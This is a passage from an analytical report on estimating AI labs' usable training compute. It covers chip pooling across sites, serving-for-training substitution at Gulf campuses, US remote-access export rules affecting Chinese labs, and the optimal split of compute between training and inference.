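|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | One or a few racks | A copy of the model | When the model changes |
| Rollouts | One or a few racks | New parameters one way, finished attempts the other | Every update or every few updates |
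| Small experiments | A cluster that can hold the whole experiment | Data and results | At the start and end |
| Pre-training | A large cluster for each copy of the model | A change to every parameter | Every step, or every round with DiLoCo |

Serving is the easiest job to place, though some laws limit where customers' data may go. Sending data through 4,800 km of fibre adds only 24 milliseconds, and DeepSeek's users already wait about 277 milliseconds for the first token.

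Distance is almost as small a problem for rollouts. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, chips can generate rollouts with a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working while new parameters are being sent. Sending the 500 gigabytes of parameters in a model like Kimi K2.6 takes 40 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. INTELLECT-2, a decentralised run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, used four times as much compute for rollouts as for updating the model, so about 80% of its compute could be far from the chips that did the updates.

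Small experiments don't need to exchange data with each other, so a lab can run one in Ohio and another in Texas. They rank below rollouts because each experiment needs a block of well-connected chips, and a few idle racks at each of fifty sites may not be enough to run even one.

Pre-training with DiLoCo can also use spare chips, at least for small models. Douillard and colleagues simulated a day-night cycle in which extra chips joined a run for part of the time. When the extra chips doubled the cluster for half of the work, training took 25% less time, exactly the saving expected if they were as useful as permanent chips. Conventional training took 2% longer than without the extra chips, because adding them and synchronising over long distances took more time than the chips saved.

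### What to count as one pool

A forecaster can count all the chips on one campus as a single pool for pre-training. Separate campuses belong in the same pool only if a dedicated link between them is fast enough for the model. A deduction of about 5% for the delay is reasonable if the developer hasn't published a figure. Sites with ordinary links belong in the pool for rollouts and serving, but their value for pre-training is uncertain.

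Suppose a lab has 1 million H100e. Two campuses with a fast link hold 400,000 and 300,000, and smaller sites with ordinary links hold the other 300,000. The lab's pool for pre-training could be any of these:

| How the lab trains | Effective pool (H100e) |
|---|---|
| On the largest campus only | 400,000 |
| On both campuses, with 5% lost to the link | 665,000 |
| On all sites with DiLoCo, if it wastes a factor of 1.5 | 667,000 |
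| On all sites with DiLoCo, if it wastes nothing | 1,000,000 |

The lab gains nothing by adding its small sites if the figure of 1.5 applies to frontier models, but gains 50% if Google's benchmark results are the better guide. Until a developer reports a frontier model trained this way, about 665,000 is the best central estimate and 1 million is an upper limit.

The small sites still help the lab train a bigger model, because they can handle serving and rollouts while the campuses do pre-training. Location therefore limits a run only when the lab wants more compute for pre-training than its linked campuses hold. That was probably rare in the past. The final runs of OpenAI's released models took only about 7% of its compute spending in 2024, and even Anthropic's largest single site held a quarter of its compute in 2025. A lab that wanted to put half of its chips into one pre-training run would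 need a fast link between campuses or a version of DiLoCo that works at that scale.

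## Step five: check whose law and control the chips are under

A lab can use two campuses joined by a fast link as one pool only if the law and its contracts let it train on both. This is rarely a problem for an American lab with chips at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. But American companies are now expanding in the Persian Gulf, and Chinese companies have been training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. In both places, a government can decide who uses the chips and for what.

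### How a site that only serves can add to training

Suppose a lab gets chips in a country where it may serve customers but not train models. A forecaster might leave those chips out of an estimate of training compute. The substitution argument explains why that could be a mistake:

1. The lab uses some of its chips at home to serve customers.
2. It gets chips abroad that it may use only for serving.
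3. It sends some of its customers' requests to the chips abroad.
4. The chips at home that used to handle those requests are now free.
5. The lab trains on them.

Take a lab with 1 million H100e at home, half of them busy with customers. If it adds 200,000 H100e abroad and moves that much serving there, its training fleet at home grows from 500,000 to 700,000. As a formula:

Chips for training = chips at home − (chips needed for serving − serving moved abroad)

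The amount of serving moved abroad can't exceed the number of chips there, or the amount of customer demand that can move.

A serving-only rule is also hard to enforce, because an inspector would struggle to tell reinforcement learning rollouts from customers' requests. A lab could use a serving-only site directly for reinforcement learning.

### The Gulf campuses

The largest test of this argument is in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus, starting with a 1 GW data centre. G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, leads the consortium building it. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that the agreement lets G42 import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the American share would be 1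 million H100e a year, more than half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis expected the campus to do both training and inference. The newsletter In & Out AI quoted the Commerce Department's promise of "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of humanity living within 3,200 km, and concluded that the campus was for inference. It found this baffling, because the largest clusters are normally used for training. The substitution argument makes the plan less strange, because a lab with enough customers can fill a very large campus with inference and do its training elsewhere.

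*If Compute is the New Oil*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, comes close to making the argument. It describes a possible future in which the United States relies on the Gulf for rapid growth in AI and supplies advanced technology in return. If the Gulf sites mainly serve customers, they would contribute to that growth through substitution.

ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* makes a related argument that China cannot make more AI chips than it already does, so each one it shipped to the Gulf would leave one fewer in China. But the substitution argument is weakest here, because the same is true of Nvidia's chips while TSMC's output is close to fixed.

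### Where would the chips have gone otherwise?

In the example, the lab gains 200,000 H100e for training if the chips abroad would otherwise have gone to another company. If the lab would otherwise have installed them in Texas, it gains nothing:

| Where the 200,000 H100e would otherwise have gone | Serving that can move abroad | Training fleet without the foreign site | Training fleet with it |
|---|---|---|---|
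| Another company | 200,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Another company | 150,000 | 500,000 | 650,000 |
| The lab's own sites at home | 200,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| The lab's own sites at home | 150,000 | 700,000 | 650,000 |

In the last row, the lab would have done better to keep its chips at home, because it has no customers to serve with 50,000 H100e abroad.

Sending a chip abroad can also add to the compute in use without leaving any country with less, if the chip would otherwise have waited in an American warehouse for electricity and a site abroad can power it. Carnegie Endowment finds that the grid, permits and political opposition increasingly limit growth in American compute, but that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

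The record in Abu Dhabi so far doesn't suggest that the Gulf builds much faster. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned capacity, were complete in December 2026. That was almost 19 months after the announcement, within the one to two years that Epoch AI considers normal for a large data centre. At the ratio of compute to power in OpenAI's 2025 fleet, 200 megawatts would run about 180,000 H100e. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2026, those 180,000 would be less than 3% of its total.

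From 2028 chip supply should respond more to demand, so a Gulf campus will take fewer chips from other sites. The campus will also matter less to a lab that can get chips elsewhere.

### Do the freed chips go to training?

Even when a foreign site adds to a lab's total compute, managers may use the extra compute to serve customers, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. A lab that is rationing its customers will probably use new serving chips to relax usage limits before it moves any chips at home off serving. The substitution argument is strongest for a lab that has met most of its demand and still wants a larger training run.

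The freed chips must also be good at training, so inference chips or chips at small sites with ordinary links would add little to pre-training. But each new chip could free several old ones if the lab installed large racks with fast links abroad and had been serving from ordinary eight-chip servers at home.

How much demand can move is harder to judge, and distance is only a small part of the difficulty. A signal from Texas to Abu Dhabi travels at least 13,000 km, which takes about 65 milliseconds each way. This delay would add nearly half to the time DeepSeek's users typically wait for a first token. People would notice it in a voice conversation, but hardly at all when a coding agent works for an hour.

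Laws on where data may go can stop Europeans' requests from being processed in Abu Dhabi or Texas. They can also force a lab to put chips in a particular country. Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that computing in many advanced economies costs more than in the Gulf or in the countries where developers are based, so a government that builds its own serving capacity may have to subsidise it or require local companies to use it. Chips placed in customers' own country free up chips in the lab's home country only if the lab was already serving those customers from home.

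AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, doubts that much work will move there. It argues that American labs have committed most of their training compute through 2027 to long-term contracts with companies such as Microsoft and Google, so only marginal training runs could go elsewhere. It considers serving businesses a larger market, but one whose customers care about price and delay. The substitution argument requires only that serving move, so the training contracts don't weaken it. Customers who won't accept a distant site do, because serving them keeps chips at home occupied.

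### What a lab risks by putting chips abroad

Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in March 2026 and damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A month later, its armed forces published a video that named Stargate, OpenAI's project at the Abu Dhabi campus, as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the Emirates are replacing the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether the plan had final approval. If it goes ahead, the sites could still serve models, but pre-training across them would need very fast links.

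Substitution makes training at home depend on what happens abroad. If the lab in the example lost its 200,000 H100e in the Gulf, it would have to drop customers or take chips back from training, which could cut its training fleet from 700,000 to 500,000 in the middle of a run.

A host government could cause the same loss by cutting off power or changing its terms. But it depends on American chips, so it would also have a lot to lose. CSIS calls this relationship "asymmetric interdependence".

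The US government also has leverage, because it can refuse licences for more chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, according to TechRound. That is about 90,000 H100e each, far less than a quota of 500,000 chips a year would suggest, though that figure doesn't include chips that American companies install for themselves.

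The approvals came with security and reporting conditions, partly because of the risk of theft. Limiting a site to serving does little to protect a model, because the site needs a full copy of the parameters to answer even a single question. Anyone who steals them gets the result of the whole training run. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping its best model at home and serving older ones abroad, but then it can move fewer of its customers' requests abroad.

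### What Chinese labs can buy and rent

Chinese labs had two legal ways to use Nvidia's chips, buying and renting, and both became much narrower in November 2026.

The United States had already banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would have given China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. But by November Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

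Renting was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover cloud computing (see the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A company that could not import an Nvidia chip into China could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way. It suspects that Chinese companies preferred third countries to the United States because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily there. Chan cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

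A new American rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) presents its purpose as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describe the main provisions:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
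- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted over one data centre or several linked ones.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future chips.
- The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.
- Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States.

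The threshold of 12 million TPP is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and an H100 counts as about 15,800. At 30% utilisation, 760 H100s could do roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A Chinese lab could still use small, unlinked sites for experiments or rollouts, but could not pre-train a frontier model on them.

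Because recommendation systems are exempt, a company such as ByteDance could run its recommendations on rented chips abroad and use the Nvidia chips this frees in China for training. It would free chips only to the extent that it could move this work out of China, and many recommendations for foreign users may already run abroad.

The rule could still change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and it is unclear how strictly BIS will enforce it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would give the policy a firmer legal basis.

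### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. The three companies may not be able to buy enough Chinese chips, because Chinese factories cannot meet demand. TSMC has also suspended some of Chinese designers' orders for advanced chips after the new rule closed one way around the licence requirement.

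Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that the gap in total computing power will shrink by only about half. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

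Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and 170 megawatts of power in November 2026. Epoch AI puts Horinger's computing capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, roughly half as many as OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025, although the two power figures may not cover the same equipment.

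Horinger is likely to fall further behind. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the world's largest data centre has been doubling every seven months. If that continues from Colossus 2, Horinger will have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity by then.

But 81,000 H100e is enough for a large training run. At 30% utilisation, the whole site could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, ten times as much as GPT-4 needed. It may be hard to reach that utilisation on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. They can free the Nvidia chips they already have for training by doing more of their serving on Chinese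 chips, as DeepSeek does.

### What has happened to Chinese training runs

The clearest delay is at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that missed its planned November 2026 release of the GLM-5.5 model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the model has about 3 trillion parameters. Z.AI hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter expected the new rule to delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

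The rule can't have caused all of this delay, because it took effect only on 19 November. The same person partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI did release a smaller model in November, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

The other evidence is warnings from Chinese companies. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models. Executives have a reason to overstate the harm while the rule is still open for comment, but Tencent has less reason to tell investors about delays it doesn't expect.

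A Chinese developer that loses a third of its compute could have to cut its research by much more than a third. Suppose it rents a third of its compute abroad and uses half of the total to serve customers. If it loses the rented chips and keeps serving everyone, the compute left for research falls from half of the original total to a sixth, a cut of two-thirds. It could make the cut smaller by limiting its customers' usage, as Anthropic did when it ran short of compute.

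American clients may soon use some of the compute that Chinese labs lose. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

### Location, ownership and the right to use

Three facts about a chip are easy to confuse: where it stands, who owns or operates it, and who may use it. They often point to different countries or companies:

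| Chips | Where they stand | Who owns or operates them | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Memphis, United States | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Nvidia chips at a YTL data centre | Johor, Malaysia | Speedmatrix | Alibaba, according to a New York Times report that The Business Times cites |
| The Abu Dhabi campus | United Arab Emirates | G42 and its partners | Mostly American companies, under the 2025 plan |

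The location of chips alone is a poor guide to who can use them to train a frontier model. Under the new rule, an operator in Johor, Malaysia, may need a licence to keep serving Alibaba but could offer the same chips to an American lab, because the two customers are headquartered in different countries. Location matters indirectly, through local laws, power supplies and dangers.

Ownership is not much better, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and Google DeepMind can use only part of Google's.

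The right to use chips is the best predictor if it covers training and lasts long enough. Anthropic may lack the right to train on the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models. It can train on Colossus 1, but the contract's 90-day notice period is shorter than a four-month training run.

An estimate of a lab's training compute should therefore start with the chips the lab can use for training throughout a run, whoever owns them. It should also include chips the lab is allowed to use only for serving, but only to the extent that they take over customer demand from chips that could train. For a Chinese lab, the estimate should count rented Nvidia chips after mid-February 2027 only if the data centre has a licence or stays below the threshold.

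## Step six: work out how a lab should split its compute

A lab that knows which chips it can train on must still decide how many to move from serving customers to research. The general rule in economics is to move compute between uses until the last unit is worth the same in each. If one more megawatt would add $50 million of value in serving and $80 million in research, the lab should move a megawatt to research. As it moves more, it has to turn away more valuable customers and run less promising experiments, so the two values get closer. Once they are equal, moving more would make the lab worse off.

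The rule applies to the last megawatt, while published figures are averages. Anthropic may have earned an average of up to $50 million per megawatt, but if it has to cut prices to find customers for one more megawatt, that megawatt earns less than that.

### Why research is hard to price

Serving a model to customers brings in money within weeks. Research brings in money only if it leads to a model that people will buy, perhaps a year later, and how much they will pay depends on what rivals have released by then. Frontier labs also can't tell in advance which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI points out that they have many plausible directions to explore and must spend heavily to find out which ideas work at scale.

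The value of research compute also depends on who uses it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models a lab as choosing how much compute to use for training, inference and research, with research output depending on both compute and human labour. A lab that hires good researchers has more ideas worth testing, so the same chips can become more valuable to it.

In the August interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel gave an example of how large the guess can be. If a lab with 20 GW raised its training share from 60% to 70%, it would move 2 GW away from serving customers. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the lab would give up $200 billion a year in revenue for research whose value nobody can calculate. Dylan Patel thought the research could still be worth more in future profits, but said the labs are "not going through that calculation."

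The split is easier to work out if a lab has already decided how good its product should be and only needs to find the cheapest mix of training and serving that achieves that quality.

### Trading training against inference

There are several ways to get the same quality with more of one kind of compute and less of the other:

- **Training a smaller model for longer.** The extra training makes up for the smaller size, and every query is cheaper. This is called overtraining, because the model gets more text than would be best if training were the only cost.
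- **Distillation.** Training a small model on a large one's answers also costs training compute and makes queries cheaper.
- **Longer reasoning.** A model with less training writes out more steps before it answers.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model makes several attempts and the system picks the best.

Villalobos and Atkinson measured some of these trades in a 2023 report for Epoch AI. They also studied pruning, which removes a model's least important parameters and retrains the rest, and tree search, in which a game-playing program looks ahead through possible moves. The last column below, *k*, is the number of tenfold increases in training compute equivalent to one tenfold increase in compute per query.

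| Technique | Trade at equal quality | Tested on | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer training | 16× the training for a fifth of the inference | Language | 1.7 |
| Pruning | 5× the training for a tenth of the inference | Images | 0.7 |
| Tree search, weak play | 40× the inference for a tenth of the training | The board game Hex | 0.6 |
| Tree search, strong play | 13× the inference for a fortieth of the training | Hex | 1.5 |
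| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 28× the inference for a tenth of the training | Code | 0.7 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | Up to 1,000,000× the inference for a thousandth of the training | Code | 0.5 |

The last row is the least certain, because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated far beyond their data. They also found that techniques add up only if they work in different ways. Longer training and tree search combined almost fully in Hex, but longer training and pruning probably can't, since both make the model smaller.

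These rates are now mainly of historical interest. The report gave no rate for longer reasoning, because in 2023 developers mostly either used it or didn't. Today's reasoning models can think for a few seconds or for hours, and reinforcement learning teaches them to use that time well.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimated a rate for this newer kind of training from OpenAI's published benchmark results. Using 100 times as much inference improved scores about as much as using 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which makes *k* equal to 2. For pre-training, Ord had earlier used a rule of thumb of 0.7, based partly on the 2023 report, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

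Ord's estimate of 2 is shaky. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that he read it from a chart with few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites a study in which a better training method more than doubled the gain from each increase in reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's methods have improved that much, *k* is now 1 or less.

The best recent measurements of overtraining come from very small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares models with the same training budget and the same inference budget. One had 455 million parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study recommends for getting the most out of a training budget. Another had only 37 million parameters and was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.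 The inference budget allowed the large model about 2 attempts per question and the small one 27. On a test of completing passages, the small model got at least one attempt right on 50% of questions, and the large model did so on 27%.

Small models won on all eight tasks, and they still won on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried further training. But no model had more than a billion parameters, and on three of the eight original tasks even the winners succeeded less than 2% of the time. The scoring also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among 27. Because the two budgets were fixed, the experiment shows which model to train with a given split, but not how to choose the split.

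The exchange rate between training and inference compute also depends on the task. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra attempts beat extra training when the task is easy and the system that picks the answer is good. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. A lab whose customers want both easy and hard tasks done, such as quick recipes and long proofs, therefore has no single exchange rate.

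Falling prices show that inference can get cheaper very quickly, but they are a poor guide to the rate. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach about the same score. The cost fell only about threefold because each token had become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. Some of that decline comes from training, through distillation and shorter reasoning, and the rest from better chips and software.

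### Erdil's result

Ege Erdil worked out the most efficient split in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Erdil started from the observation that training and inference were using similar amounts of compute, for no obvious reason. OpenAI was then generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, while labs trained models on roughly 10 trillion. Training takes three times as much compute per token, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

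Let *T* be training compute, *I* the compute per query and *N* the number of queries the model will answer, so that serving takes *N* × *I*. Suppose that quality stays constant as long as *T* × *I*ᵏ does, with *k* as in the table. The lab wants the lowest total, *T* + *N* × *I*:

1. To keep quality at some level *Q*, training must be *T* = *Q* ÷ *I*ᵏ.
2. The total is then *Q* ÷ *I*ᵏ + *N* × *I*.
3. Spending more per query lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where a tiny change in *I* affects both equally, which happens when *k* × *Q* ÷ *I*ᵏ⁺¹ = *N*.
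4. Multiplying both sides by *I* gives ***N* × *I* = *k* × *T***.

Serving should take *k* times as much compute as training. When *k* is 1, they should take the same amount.

Take a lab that spends 100 units on training and 400 on serving, with *k* equal to 1. If it doubles training, it can halve the cost of each query:

| Training | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 |
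| 400 | 100 | 500 |

The lab saves a fifth and its customers notice no difference. If it doubles training again, it loses everything it saved.

The split isn't very sensitive to *k*:

| *k* | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |

All the rates above, old and new, are between 0.5 and 2, so training should take between a third and two-thirds of a lab's compute. Small mistakes waste little. When an even split is best, a 60:40 split needs only 2% more compute to get the same result and a 70:30 split needs 9% more, so a lab could be well away from the best split without its managers noticing. An 80:20 split, though, needs 25% more.

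The number of queries affects the total compute but not the split. If the lab in the example expects twice as many queries, it should use 283 for training and 283 for serving instead of 200 for each. A lab with a more popular product should therefore do a larger training run, even if it doesn't want a better model.

A lab can also start with a fixed number of chips and try to get the most output from them. Epoch AI uses the same trade-off to model output as proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ, where *I* is now all the compute spent on inference and *c* is 1 ÷ *k*. The best split is the same. When *c* is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples the output, because the lab runs twice as much inference on a model that produces twice as much per unit of inference compute.

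### How well does the formula describe a real lab?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, as the formula predicts when *k* is 1. That is weak support, because the formula leaves out much of what a lab has to consider.

The exchange rate holds only over a limited range. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for training and 10,000 for serving. With *k* equal to 1, it should move to 1,000 for each. But if nobody knows how to cut the compute per query by more than a factor of five without losing quality, it has to stop at 500 for training and 2,000 for serving, so serving still takes 80% of the total. Erdil considers this the most likely way for the result to fail. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a simple model in which training also makes each further attempt more useful. While that effect lasts, a lab should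 train more than a fixed exchange rate suggests.

The formula also leaves out differences in the cost of a FLOP. Labs pay for chips by the hour, and utilisation is often lower in serving, so a FLOP often costs more there than in training. The formula still works if *T* and *N* × *I* are measured in money, but equal spending can then mean far more FLOPs for training.

A bigger problem is that the lab has to choose *T* before it knows *N*. Suppose it uses 200 units of compute on training and expects to use 200 on serving, but gets four times as many queries. Its total is then 1,000, when a model designed for that demand would have needed 800. The lab may not have 1,000, because data centres take a year or more to build. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. If demand grows at that rate, a forecast that has the growth rate right but the timing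 off by a year will be off by a factor of ten.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the result to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. A lab buys its compute first and has a target for the split, but the actual split "gets determined by demand". If fewer customers come than expected, the lab has plenty of chips for research but loses money. If more come, it makes a profit but has fewer chips left for research.

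Labs also replace their models often. If the lab in the example replaces its model every six months instead of every year, each model answers half as many queries. The lab should then spend 141 on training each model and 141 on serving it, which comes to 283 on training and 283 on serving over the year. The split is still even, but each training run is 30% smaller. How often a lab replaces its models therefore strongly affects a forecast of its largest training run but hardly changes a forecast of the share of compute that goes to training.

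Some estimates of training's share may be very high because they ignore replacement. Kumar and Manning note that *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, puts 90% of compute into training in 2024 and 70% in 2028, far above Dean's 40%. *GATE* keeps adding compute to a single training run that never ends, so early training never goes out of date.

### Where experiments belong

Erdil's formula covers one model whose design the lab already knows, and it leaves out experiments. Denain and Wu criticise the popular picture of "two big buckets", training and inference, because it also leaves out experiments.

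The derivation can include experiments. If 1% more experiments improve the model as much as *a*% more training, the plan that needs the least compute uses *a* × *T* for experiments. Dylan Patel estimates that a typical lab uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the model itself and 40% for inference. If that split minimized compute, *a* would be 5 and *k* would be 4, twice the highest rate anyone has measured. Counting experiments as training instead makes *k* equal to 0.67, well within the measured range, so whether the lab's split looks efficient depends on how its experiments are counted.

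Experiments probably deserve a separate category, because a better training method found through them also helps with the next model, while much of a final run's value disappears when the lab replaces the model it produced. That is a good reason to give experiments more compute than a calculation for one model would suggest.

Labs may also keep final runs small because they can't use more chips well. Dylan Patel says that many clusters are hard to coordinate, and that generating more rollouts doesn't always make a model better. If so, adding a chip to the final run would help less than adding it to an experiment, and the lab is right to keep the run small. A forecast that assigned all the experimental compute to one run would give that run more FLOPs, but the resulting model wouldn't necessarily be better.

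### Should research take a larger share?

The formula gives the cheapest way to reach a given quality, but labs compete to reach it first. A lab that arrives six months late with a cheaper model may have lost its customers. When Amodei questioned the gains from spending $1 trillion a year on compute instead of $300 billion, Dwarkesh Patel replied that there would be gains if a competitor was spending a trillion.

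Competition encourages labs to put more compute into research, up to a point. Dwarkesh Patel observed that few technologies spread as fast as new AI algorithms, so a lab may fund a discovery that its rivals soon use. Amodei expects competition to push research budgets up without removing all profit, because only three or four companies can afford to take part.

Amodei suggested that a lab use roughly half its compute for research. He argued against going much higher because returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of research compute yields roughly the same improvement. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion therefore helps about as much as raising it from $5 billion to $7 billion, since both multiply research compute by 1.4, but the larger increase takes ten times as much money. Amodei thought the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving models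 or hiring engineers.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that this treats the one-half share as fixed. If progress is fast and more compute makes it faster, a lab should put more than half into research and forgo the profit. Dylan Patel went further in August and predicted that labs will give "less and less compute to inference over time", even as each megawatt of inference earns more. He thinks labs will prefer building artificial general intelligence to paying dividends.

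That makes sense only if it satisfies the equal-value rule. With logarithmic returns, one more gigawatt of research is worth *V* ÷ *R*, where *R* is the gigawatts already in research and *V* is the value the lab puts on a given percentage increase in *R*. Research should grow until this equals *p*, the value of one more gigawatt of serving, so *R* = *V* ÷ *p*.

Suppose a lab has 20 GW and uses 12 GW (60%) for research. If serving becomes twice as valuable and *V* stays the same, the lab should cut research to 6 GW. It should raise research to 14 GW only if *V* grows 2.3-fold. Rising revenue per megawatt is therefore in itself a reason to do less research, and Dylan Patel's prediction is right only if the value of research rises even faster.

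AI that does research could have that effect. Human researchers are scarce, which is one reason extra chips bring diminishing returns. If models can design and run experiments, a lab can use some of its chips as additional researchers, and each improvement helps it make the next one sooner. But in October 2026, Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and development, and answered "Not yet". The argument therefore suits a forecast for 2028 better than one for early 2027.

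Dylan Patel believes the shift has already begun. Anthropic was adding more compute each month while its revenue was no longer growing faster, which he takes as proof that more of the new compute was going to research. The same pattern would appear if Anthropic had cut its prices or started serving a model that needs more compute per query, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Amodei pointed out that a lab that put all its compute into training would have no revenue, and could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. A lab therefore needs to use some of its compute for serving, however valuable its research is. If a megawatt of compute costs $13 million a year and earns $50 million a year when used for serving, the lab needs 26% of its compute in serving to cover the cost of all of it, before salaries. It could put up to 74% into research without outside money.

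That maximum falls when token prices fall. If serving earned only $25 million per megawatt, the lab would need to use 52% of its compute for serving to break even. If it still used 60% for research, it would spend more than it earns, and investors would have to cover the difference.

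## How to find out a lab's actual split

If the best share for training can be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, a forecaster also needs to know what share labs actually use. Labs seldom publish this, so outsiders estimate it from company accounts, leaked documents, power capacity and rental prices.

Electricity use and rental costs show only a lab's total compute, because a chip uses power and costs rent whether it is training a model or answering a customer. Finding the split requires accounts or leaks that separate spending on research from spending on serving customers.

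### From a cloud bill to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 from what the company paid for it. Its cloud bill was reportedly $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising so fast, Anthropic was already paying more at the end of 2024 than its average for that year, at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year. The rest is a division:

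Chips = $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours in a year) = about 209,000 H100e

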